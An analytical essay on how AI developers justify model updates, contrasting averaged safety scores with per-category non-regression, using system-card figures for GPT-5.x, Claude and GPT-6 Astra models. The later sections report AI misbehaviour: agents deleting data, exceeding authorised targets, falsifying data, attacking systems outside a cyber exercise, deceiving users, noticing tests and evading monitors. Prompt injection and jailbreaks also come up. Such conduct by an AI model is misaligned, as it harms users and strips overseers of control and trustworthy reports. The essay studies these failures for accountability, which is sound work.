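# May a new AI model be less safe in one respect if it is safer overall? Global equivalence and per-hazard non-regression

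## Two ways to say that a new model is no less safe

Companies that offer AI language models often replace the model behind a product, either with a newly trained one or with a further-trained version of an existing one. Such a replacement is a model update, and the older model is the predecessor. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the everyday model in ChatGPT, with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the release, labels the new models "August" because July versions with the same names stayed in use in the coding tool Codex.

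When a business builds its product on another company's model, updates to that model can arrive without notice and outside the business's control, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The business may then be running a version it hasn't checked.

The new model may well be less safe than the old one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measures how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, break constraints while pursuing a target. It compares nine pairs of older and newer models, each pair from one product family, on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. It rose from 40.0% in Grok 4.1 to 62.8% in Grok 4.20. Forty scenarios is a small set, and the paper bases its claim on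 the regressions in the Grok and GPT families rather than on every pair.

So each update needs a defence, usually a comparative safety claim that the new model is at least as safe as a named predecessor. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Comparison with a baseline was one of the types of argument they found. It is practical because anyone with access to two models can give them the same test, even though nobody can look up the true risk of either.

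An update can make a model safer in some respects and less safe in others, so "no less safe" can mean two things. Global equivalence compares total safety, so a model may get worse on one kind of harm if gains elsewhere make up for it. Per-hazard non-regression compares each kind of harm separately, and a model fails if it gets worse on any of them by more than a small allowance.

### How developers measure safety by category

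Developers sort possible harms into hazard categories, such as self-harm, hate or help with cyberattacks, and test each one separately. In each test, the model answers a set of prompts. OpenAI's main set consists of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, and the company built it around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. A grader checks each answer against the developer's policy for that category; in OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* the grader is an automatic tool. The score for the category is the share of answers that pass, which OpenAI labels "not_unsafe".

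For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also runs long conversations in which a simulated user responds to the model, and scores the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. A companion metric, "not_overrefuse", measures whether the model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

The test prompts are deliberately hard, so a failure rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. OpenAI also runs these tests of disallowed content without system-level safeguards, such as filters that may stop a harmful answer before a user sees it. Policies, graders and test sets change over time, so the company warns against comparing scores across its older reports. Comparing two models therefore requires fresh results for both, on the same prompts and with the same grader.

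OpenAI reported that Sol performs "comparably" to GPT-5.5 Instant in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. "Comparably" meant that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than showing that nothing got worse.

### The two rules in symbols

For each hazard category i, rᵢ is the predecessor's risk and rᵢ′ is the new model's. In the simplest case, the risk is the share of unsafe answers, or 100% minus the score.

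Global equivalence needs a weight wᵢ for each category, zero or greater, which fixes how much a change there counts against a change elsewhere. The new model passes if

Σ wᵢrᵢ′ ≤ Σ wᵢrᵢ

where Σ means "add up over all categories". Only the ratios between the weights matter, so one can scale them to sum to one, and the two sides become weighted averages. If the weights reflect how often dangerous requests of each kind come up and how much damage an unsafe answer does, each side is a rough estimate of expected harm. (The word "global" echoes a French rule for railways and similar systems, under which a new system must be "globally at least as good" as an existing one, in the translation that Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, give.)

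Per-hazard non-regression has no weights. It has a tolerance eᵢ for each category, the largest worsening that still counts as no regression. The new model passes if

rᵢ′ ≤ rᵢ + eᵢ for every i

The tolerance may be zero. In practice developers need some room, because test results fluctuate even when a model has not changed.

The first rule is a single inequality covering all the categories, while the second has one inequality per category, and the model must satisfy every one. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, set out the same pair of conditions for model updates in general. They divide a model's work into "slices", which might be tasks, languages or groups of customers, and, unlike here, a higher score is better. They also show that a developer can use the slice-by-slice condition to decide which candidates may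 be released, and then rank those by a weighted sum of the changes.

The per-hazard rule allows some offsetting within each category, because a category's score is an average over many prompts. A new model could respond worse than the old one to teenagers who mention self-harm but better to adults who do, and the self-harm score might not change. The rule's strictness therefore depends on how narrowly the developer defines the categories.

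### One model, two verdicts

The following figures are invented. They give the share of unsafe answers for a predecessor and its replacement in three categories.

| Hazard category | Predecessor | New model | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2% | 3% | +1 |
| Hate | 6% | 3% | −3 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 4% | 3% | −1 |
| Average, equal weights | 4% | 3% | −1 |

With equal weights, the average falls from 4% to 3%, so the new model easily passes the test of global equivalence. If the tolerance is half a percentage point in each category, however, the model fails the per-hazard rule, because self-harm has worsened by a full point. A developer could truthfully announce that unsafe answers are down by a quarter, even though they are up by half in the one category that a crisis-line charity cares about.

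The first verdict also depends on the weights. If self-harm gets 80% of the weight and the other two categories get 10% each, the weighted risk rises from 2.6% to 3.0%, and the same model with the same test results fails global equivalence too. If hate and cyberattacks count equally, the weighted risk rises whenever self-harm counts more than four times as much as either of them. At exactly four times, the one-point loss on self-harm cancels the gains of three points and one point on the other two.

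### What refusing to choose weights commits one to

If every tolerance is zero, a model passes the per-hazard rule exactly when it passes the global rule under every choice of non-negative weights.

Per-hazard non-regression implies that the weighted sum does not increase, for any non-negative weights. If no category got worse, then rᵢ′ ≤ rᵢ for every i. Multiplying each inequality by its weight wᵢ ≥ 0 and adding the results gives Σ wᵢrᵢ′ ≤ Σ wᵢrᵢ.

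For the other direction, suppose the model passes the global rule under every choice of weights. One such choice gives self-harm a weight of one and every other category a weight of zero. Each sum then reduces to its self-harm term, so passing the rule means that the new model's self-harm risk is no greater than its predecessor's. The same argument works for every other category, so none of them got worse.

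Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, proved this for economic indices such as the Human Development Index, which combines measures of health, education and standard of living. One country outranks another under all weights exactly when it does at least as well in each dimension.

The proof still works if every category must count for something, which answers the objection that nobody would give hate and cyberattacks a weight of zero. Suppose one category got worse by d and no other category improved by more than M. If the first category has weight 1 − δ and the others share the remaining δ, the weighted total changes by at least (1 − δ)d − δM, which is above zero whenever δ is smaller than d/(d + M). In the invented example d is 1 and M is 3, so once self-harm carries more than three quarters of the weight, the new model fails however one divides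 the rest.

Suppose a developer says that a new model is no less safe but won't say how much a loss on self-harm counts against a gain on hate. The claim then has to hold under every choice of weights, which commits the developer to the per-hazard rule with zero tolerance. Publishing a plain average doesn't avoid this, because it is itself a choice to weight every hazard equally.

Some rules, described later, fall between these two. Someone might decline to fix the weights exactly but still rule out extreme ones. If no category may carry more than half the weight, the new model in the example passes under every remaining choice of weights. At worst, the total stays the same, which happens when the weight is split evenly between self-harm and cyberattacks. Foster and colleagues treat the general case, where the fewer weightings a person considers, the more comparisons hold under all of them.

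Two further consequences follow. First, a model that fails the per-hazard rule is not thereby more dangerous than its predecessor. In the example, the predecessor is worse on hate and on cyberattacks, so it would fail the same rule if one treated it as the newcomer. Without weights the two models are simply unranked. A developer still has to run one of them, and in Zhang and colleagues' procedure it is the old one: unless the evidence clears the new model in every slice, the old one stays. That is a decision about who bears the burden of proof. It is no finding that the old model is safer. (Unranked pairs need not be the norm, either. Foster and colleagues found that a significant share of the country comparisons in the Human Development Index held under all weights.)

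Second, the per-hazard rule requires less of the measurements. A developer might measure self-harm as a share of unsafe messages and cyber risk as the number of attack tasks a model can complete. The developer can see whether each figure went up or down on its own scale, but as Zhang and colleagues note, a sum of different metrics needs an explicit conversion between them. Foster and colleagues make the stronger point that a dimension-by-dimension verdict does not change when the individual scales are stretched or squeezed, as long as their order is kept. With zero tolerance, the developer only needs to know which of two results is worse. A tolerance above zero needs a unit within its own category, but no conversion between categories.

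The per-hazard rule is stricter than global equivalence only when its tolerances are zero. When they are positive, a model can pass either rule and fail the other. Suppose a new model is 0.4 points worse in all three categories of the example. With a tolerance of half a point, it passes the per-hazard rule, but it fails global equivalence under any weights because no category improved.

### Whether the risk fell, and whether it is acceptable

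People who argue about a release often fail to separate three questions: whether total risk fell, whether any category got worse, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Global equivalence is a test for the first, given a set of weights, and per-hazard non-regression is a test for the second, but neither is a test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The gap between the first two also appears outside chatbots. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (Wu, 2026) tested path-planning software for self-driving cars and found overall scores that agreed to three significant digits even though several critical components had got worse. Wu's method for judging such software therefore includes a separate condition, "safety non-compensation", under which a good overall score cannot make up for a loss in a critical component.

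Unlike the first two questions, the third does not involve the predecessor. A new model could halve the risk in every category, pass both rules under any weights, and still be too dangerous to release if its predecessor was dangerous enough. Another could go from one unsafe answer in a million to two, fail both rules at zero tolerance, and still be acceptable. Engineers in older industries distinguish between acceptable and tolerable risks. Haugen and Rausand describe an acceptable risk as one that people are prepared to take largely as it is, and a tolerable risk as one they live with for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where they can. Either judgement requires a standard other than the predecessor's safety.

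Showing that a new model is no worse than the old one can still establish that its risk is acceptable, but only if someone has already shown that the old model's risk was acceptable and people use the new model in much the same way. Lee and colleagues found that "no worse than" arguments often rest on a baseline whose own status nobody has defined.

European rules try to close this gap by comparing models one risk at a time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lets a developer skip some work, such as independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of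 control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Being similarly safe on one risk does not count towards the other three. For each risk, all of the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin. These benchmarks measure both general and risk-specific capabilities, so a higher score may indicate greater risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

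In general, a model can serve as the reference only if it has gone through its own full assessment and that assessment found its risks acceptable. Models already on the market when the code appeared are exempt from this condition unless there are other reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable, so some comparisons may use a predecessor that nobody formally assessed. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another that the newer model can match, or to do the work it had skipped.

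## Released models that regressed in some categories, and the reasons developers gave

Developers have released models that score worse than their predecessors in some hazard categories. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of these results in safety reports called system cards. They usually explain the more visible losses, but rarely by arguing that gains elsewhere made up for them. Among the releases below, OpenAI openly made that argument for only one, GPT-6 Astra.

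### GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August release, compares Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest available reasoning setting because most use happens at that setting. The table shows the share of answers that were safe or, for simulated conversations, the share of messages that were safe. An asterisk marks a change that OpenAI treated as statistically significant.

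| Test | Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Violent illicit behaviour | 96.7% | 95.9% | −0.8 |
| | Non-violent illicit behaviour | 98.7% | 99.7% | +1.0 |
| | Extremism | 94.3% | 90.6% | −3.7 |
| | Hate | 96.5% | 98.2% | +1.7 |
| | Self-harm | 93.7% | 93.4% | −0.3 |
| | Gore | 82.7% | 76.5% | −6.2* |
| | Sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% | −5.6* |
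| | Sexual content involving minors | 93.9% | 92.2% | −1.7 |
| Users under 18 | Age-restricted goods, dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% | +14.0 |
| | Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | +0.9 |
| | Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | +17.3 |
| | Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | −1.6 |
| | Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | +1.0 |
| | Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | +4.0 |
| Prompts with images | Hate | 99.2% | 98.6% | −0.6 |
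| | Extremism | 98.2% | 95.0% | −3.2 |
| | Self-harm | 93.8% | 92.3% | −1.5 |
| | Erotic content | 100.0% | 98.6% | −1.4 |
| Simulated conversations | Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | −1.0 |
| | Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | −2.8 |
| | Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | −6.6* |

OpenAI found three significant changes in these 21 rows, all for the worse. The most troubling is on self-harm, where 9.9% of Sol's messages in the simulated conversations broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the June version. Scores on the test that grades a single answer about self-harm barely changed, so the problem seems to lie in how Sol behaves over a long exchange.

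OpenAI addressed the regressions separately. For sexual content, it cited an additional system-level safeguard in ChatGPT meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. Further protections restrict both sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18. It named no such safeguard for adults shown gore, so it gave no justification for that regression in their case. For self-harm, it reported seeing no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model online. It said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

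On these hard prompts, 8.6% of Sol's answers were unsafe, against 3.0% for the June version. How far the sexual-content filter offsets this increase depends on whether the June version already had the filter. If the June version ran without it, the filter must stop about two thirds of Sol's unsafe answers to bring ChatGPT back to its old level. If the June version already had it, and the filter stops the same share of unsafe answers from both models, users see nearly three times as many unsafe answers to these prompts as before.

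Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) had warned that online results like this one have wide error bars, because bad responses in sensitive situations are extremely rare and the trials are fairly small. Online trials do capture how people really use a model, while the offline tests come closer to a worst case, typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already responded badly. A model could therefore get worse in those conversations without any visible change in an online trial.

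Sol also had large gains outside the table. It made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, its length-adjusted score rose from 38.4 to 54.0. OpenAI reported these gains separately and did not offer them as a reason to accept more failures on self-harm. A supporter of global equivalence could still count them toward overall safety, since a wrong medical answer can hurt someone.

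### What an average of the GPT-5.6 scores would show

OpenAI published no average of the 21 rows. An equally weighted average calculated from its figures leads to a different conclusion depending on which tests are included. Many of the differences are not significant, so the averages illustrate the method and don't measure Sol's safety.

Across the eight categories of disallowed content, Sol's average share of unsafe answers rises from 5.8% to 7.8%, and six categories get worse. By this measure, Sol fails global equivalence as well as the per-hazard rule.

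Adding the six rows for users under 18 turns the fall into a rise of 1.4 points. All 21 rows together, including those for images and simulated conversations, still show a rise of 0.14 points, even though 14 of them fell.

That result comes from two rows, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, which improved by 17.3 and 14 points. Without them, the other 19 rows fall by about 1.5 points on average. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences in the under-18 tests, though it described the change on age-restricted goods as a gain. The test probably contains few distinct conversations if a 17-point rise isn't significant. A developer who relied on the 21-row average would be using two gains that OpenAI did not consider statistically established to offset three losses that it did.

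Equal weight per row is not equal weight per hazard, either. Self-harm appears in four rows and eating disorders in one, so self-harm gets four times the weight simply because OpenAI tests it in four ways. (How one ought to choose the weights is a separate problem.)

Whether a model counts as having regressed depends just as much on which predecessor it is compared with. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and again in June, and its card includes scores for every version.

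| Category | Original GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% |

Sol is better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant in all three categories where it significantly regressed from the June update, and its average over the eight rows of disallowed content is 5.9 points higher. On self-harm in long conversations, Sol is worse only when compared with the June update, which was at most about two months old. OpenAI used the June update as its baseline, which is the harder comparison and the right one for a user who had that version the day before Sol's release.

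The last row of the table shows that Sol lost 1.7 points from the June update on sexual content involving minors, which OpenAI did not count as significant. The June update had already lost 5.2 points, so Sol is almost seven points below the May version. If each release is compared only with the one before it, a category can lose a good deal in steps that look small.

Luna regressed less than Sol. OpenAI described it as comparable to the June version on disallowed content "with the exception of gore", almost the same phrase it used for Sol, but Luna's gore score improved from 82.7% to 86.5%. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, however, Luna scored 91.1%, also well below the June version's 96.7%. OpenAI's comments on that test discussed only Sol.

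### Earlier OpenAI releases

Like the August release, GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025, regressed in some categories. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons for longer, had what OpenAI called "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content compared with its predecessor. OpenAI released the model and wrote that it was working on improvements.

GPT-5.1 Instant's results again depended on the baseline. It beat the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant on all of these tests, but did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. For emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, early online measurements also suggested a regression from the October version, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI still released the model and promised to investigate.

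The scores improved, as promised, with GPT-5.2, which followed a month later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the Thinking version's score rose from 74.9% to 85.9% on harassment, from 82.4% to 92.3% on hate, and from 92.7% to 94.0% on sexual content. These gains are relative to GPT-5.1, so they don't prove that the model regained GPT-5's level.

In November OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking had regressed on self-harm prompts with images, and promised to work on the problem. By December the score had risen only slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%. OpenAI then examined the failures by hand and found that the grader had marked some acceptable answers as unsafe. It concluded that the model met its requirements for launch and said it would correct the grader later.

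The Thinking version of GPT-5.2 recovered, but the Instant version regressed in two of the same categories, falling from 83.6% to 77.0% on harassment and from 89.7% to 80.2% on hate. OpenAI gave no specific reason for either fall. It wrote that both GPT-5.2 models "generally perform on par with or better than" their predecessors, and highlighted gains on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The Instant version's score rose from 88.3% to 99.5% on mental health and slightly on self-harm, but fell from 94.5% to 93.8% on emotional reliance. Its equal-weight average across all eleven categories in the table fell by about 0.6 points.

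OpenAI did explain the Instant version's weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The share of safe answers dropped from 97.6% to 87.8%. OpenAI found that part of the drop came from grader errors and that the rest appeared to be a real regression in some cases involving illicit behaviour, which it said it would investigate for future updates. It added that the model still beat the 85.0% scored by the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant.

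OpenAI found in internal testing that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text, even though its published score on sexual content rose from 91.7% to 92.7%. The model would therefore have passed a per-hazard rule for sexual content based only on that score. OpenAI responded to the drop in refusals with safeguards in ChatGPT and reported that the extra protections for known minors seemed to be working well.

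The Thinking version of GPT-5.2 similarly improved in one situation and regressed in another, within a single kind of harm. Deception, which in OpenAI's sense includes inventing facts and misreporting what a tool returned, fell from 7.7% to 1.6% of responses in real traffic. But in tests that asked about a missing image and gave strict instructions about the form of the answer, the rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI explained that the model had put following instructions ahead of admitting that it couldn't answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking is much more honest overall if each situation is weighted by how often it comes up, but a user whose image fails to upload may be more likely to get a deceptive answer.

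The clearest case of a developer blaming a measurement error is GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. It scored 86.8% on hate, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the low score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content, and says that answering them does not violate OpenAI's policies. OpenAI left the figure in the table and explained it in a note.

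That explanation is plausible, since translating hateful text does not necessarily promote it. But both models were scored on the same benchmark, so harmless translation requests can explain the fall only if the newer model handled them differently, presumably by translating more often. The model's behaviour therefore did change, and OpenAI was arguing that the change did no harm.

The score for extremism fell by the same amount, from 100% to 92.5%, with no separate note. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 was on par with its predecessor and that regressions were not statistically significant "for most categories", but it did not name the categories in which they were significant. It also reran real conversations using the new model and judged it slightly more misaligned than its predecessor as a coding agent, meaning that it more often acted against its users' intentions. Nearly all of those cases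 were low in severity, and the rate at the second-highest severity level was 0.01% for both models.

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi criticized OpenAI's analysis of another regression, a fall in resistance to prompt injection from 99.8% to 96.3%. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page, in order to hijack the model. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. The blogger found the analysis inadequate for a problem of such practical importance, and also doubted that a test on which a model scores 99.8% is realistic.

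### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic has reported similar losses, and its defence relies heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model before a conversation begins. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It wrote that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, had largely fixed them, and that it was working on a remedy in the training of future models.

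Anthropic also described its next version's results on harmful requests as mixed compared with Mythos 5. The *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer exchanges. The safety instructions on claude.ai improved its answers in both settings.

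A system prompt protects only the product that uses it. A business that builds its own service on the model has to write its own instructions, and it cannot assume that a regression Anthropic has fixed on claude.ai is also fixed in its service.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Whether it had regressed therefore depended on which model it was compared with. It went along with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

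Anthropic has sometimes defended a model by arguing that its remaining risk is small enough, even if the risk is higher than for earlier models. Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) rates the risk from misalignment as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

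### GPT-6 Astra and the argument over offsetting

GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's top model in September 2026. OpenAI called it "our most aligned model". An aligned model is roughly one that does what its users and developers intend and stays within the limits they set. In one test of difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

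OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains broader evidence. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding tool, had Sol and Astra each carry out the next step in a simulation, and used an automatic monitor to flag bad behaviour. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times at the second-highest severity level or above. The second-highest level covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In simulated office work, where the models handled messages, purchases and files, the share of runs with a misaligned outcome fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. When the models were given a policy on when to ask for approval, the share was 8.0% with Sol and 3.0% with Astra.

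The same card reports that monitoring systems are less able to detect misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It wrote that these results "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". This is an example of offsetting, since OpenAI accepted that a model could be somewhat harder to monitor if it misbehaved less often.

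OpenAI had supporting reasons too. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stressed that the findings came largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company also extended its monitoring to all external use in which Astra works with tools. This added about 20% to the computing cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against a misbehaving model and monitoring as an additional layer.

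The Next Web called the loss "an important qualification" to the claim about alignment. It argued that making a model misbehave less is a separate problem from detecting when it misbehaves, and that detection gets harder if the model is better at hiding what it does.

The objection concerns the evidence for the gain as well as how to weigh the gain against the loss, because monitoring supplies part of that evidence. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. If that text has become less informative, some of the fall in flags may come from poorer detection. By contrast, a worse result on gore gives no reason to doubt a better result on hate.

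Suppose the monitor catches 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 80% of Astra's (both rates are invented), and that every flag is correct. Sol's 73 flags then imply about 81 real cases, of which the monitor missed eight. Astra's 34 flags imply about 42 or 43, of which it missed eight or nine. Astra would still misbehave about half as often as Sol, as OpenAI reported, but at least as many cases would go unnoticed. Whether the trade was good would then depend on how much worse an unnoticed case is than one that staff can stop or repair.

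Evidence from outside testers is mixed. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that it falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for Sol. Astra also often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

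OpenAI partly addressed the worry about test awareness by leaving out every simulated coding task in which either model had voiced a suspicion of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol at the second-highest level, though this doesn't rule out suspicions that a model never voices. The office simulations are stronger evidence that Astra behaves better, because they count outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data, which don't depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Astra probably does behave better than Sol in situations like the ones tested. It is less certain how far this carries over to untested situations, where OpenAI would most need good monitoring. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

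Whether Astra breaks the per-hazard rule depends on which hazards are listed. OpenAI reported that Astra matched or beat Sol across its tests of unsafe answers, and that a loss on hateful images was not significant. Monitorability is a condition for discovering harm, not a kind of harm like hate or self-harm. A developer that listed only harms could therefore truthfully report no significant regression on those tests and leave out the change in monitorability, the most disputed change in the release.

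OpenAI did commit in the card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It promised more detail in the coming months. This resembles a per-hazard rule with a tolerance, but OpenAI gives no figure for the tolerance, and by measuring from Astra's level it accepts the loss that has already happened. The exception also allows OpenAI to substitute a different kind of evidence for monitoring. Still, OpenAI concedes that better alignment scores cannot justify an unlimited loss of monitoring.

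### Which reasons rely on offsetting

Developers give seven kinds of explanation in these cards, and most do not weigh a gain on one hazard against a loss on another.

| Reason for releasing the model | Example | Does it rely on offsetting? |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is not statistically significant | GPT-5.6 Sol on extremism | No |
| The measurement is wrong | GPT-5.5 on hate | No |
| Another safeguard covers the loss | GPT-5.6 Sol on sexual content; Claude Fable 5 on self-harm | Only within the same hazard |
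| The loss does not appear in real use | GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm | No |
| A later version will fix it | GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment | Yes, but unstated |
| The remaining risk is low | Claude Sonnet 5 on misalignment | No |
| Gains elsewhere outweigh the loss | GPT-6 Astra on monitorability | Yes |

A supporter of per-hazard non-regression can accept the first two reasons in principle, because if either is true, the category did not get worse. Whether to accept them in a particular case depends largely on how good the evidence is.

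A developer who cites another safeguard concedes that the model got worse but claims that the product as a whole leaves users no worse off. This claim is also compatible with the per-hazard rule, provided that the developer compares the old and new products with all safeguards running. OpenAI's tests of disallowed content leave the safeguards out, so they can show that the model got worse but not whether the safeguards make up for it.

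When developers defend a regression by pointing to real use, they change the mix of conversations behind the score. They still score self-harm separately and don't offset it against hate, but within the self-harm category the many ordinary conversations count for more and the few extreme ones for less. For a hazard whose worst cases are rare and deadly, that can matter as much as offsetting one category against another.

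A promise to fix a regression later is not a reason to release the model now, because the developer could keep the old model until the fix is ready. Releasing the new one makes sense only if it offers some benefit in the meantime, such as better safety in other categories or a more useful product. OpenAI did not say what that benefit was for GPT-5.1 Thinking. If the benefit is usefulness, even global equivalence does not support the release, because under that rule only a reduction in other risks can offset an increased risk.

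Calling the remaining risk low may be a good reason to release a model, but it is no longer a comparative claim.

OpenAI gave no specific reason for the regressions on gore for adults in GPT-5.6 Sol, harassment and hate in GPT-5.2 Instant, and extremism in GPT-5.5. For the last two models, it said only that the new model was "on par" or "generally on par" with its predecessor. This is a loose form of global equivalence, since categories that held steady or improved can offset the ones that fell. OpenAI gave no weights that a critic could dispute, and didn't say how many categories may fall, or how far, before "generally on par" stops being true.

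## How an overall safety score hides losses in single categories

An overall safety score, like the phrase "generally on par", sums up many categories at once. It may be an average, the share of unsafe answers across all prompts, or a grade. One category can get much worse while the overall score stays level or improves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the average improved or worsened depended on which tests were included. The examples below use invented figures unless they name a model.

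### Gains that cancel losses

Suppose a developer tests five categories, and the old model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the prompts in each. The new model's rate is 4% in four categories and 9% in the fifth. Both models average 5%, although the rate in the fifth category has nearly doubled.

An equally weighted average of n categories stays the same if one category falls by d points and each of the others rises by d/(n − 1) points. One-point gains in the other categories can therefore hide a four-point loss when there are five categories, or a nine-point loss when there are ten. Adding categories makes the test more thorough, but it also makes the average less sensitive to each one. With only a few hundred prompts, a one-point gain is hard to tell from chance, so one clear loss may be offset in the average by several gains that may be due to chance.

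Published overall scores can also hide losses outside safety. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores AI developers on how much they disclose about the training of their models, with one point for each requirement they meet. The language models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 had gained three points, including one for computing hardware, and lost three, including one for the amount of computing in the final training run. Across 24 such comparisons, *What Carries Forward?* counted 28 gains and 38 losses.

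### Large categories and saturated ones

Some testers pool all their prompts and report the share of unsafe answers. In the next example, 900 prompts are about hate and 100 are about self-harm.

| | Hate (900 prompts) | Self-harm (100 prompts) | All 1,000 prompts | Average of the two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 54 unsafe (6%) | 4 unsafe (4%) | 5.8% | 5% |
| New model | 36 unsafe (4%) | 16 unsafe (16%) | 5.2% | 10% |

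The pooled figure improves while unsafe answers on self-harm quadruple. Pooling weights each category by its number of prompts, so hate counts nine times as much as self-harm here. These weights may only reflect which prompts were easiest to collect, rather than a deliberate choice.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, examined ten earlier safety datasets. Together, they contained nearly three times as many prompts on fraud, sexually explicit content or social stereotypes as on self-harm. At a ratio of three to one, a one-point gain on fraud cancels a three-point loss on self-harm in the overall score. *SORRY-Bench* avoids this imbalance by using ten prompts in each of 44 categories, but each category then makes up only 1/44 of the overall score. If a new model fails three more of the ten self-harm prompts, its self-harm score drops by 30 points and its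 overall score by only 0.7.

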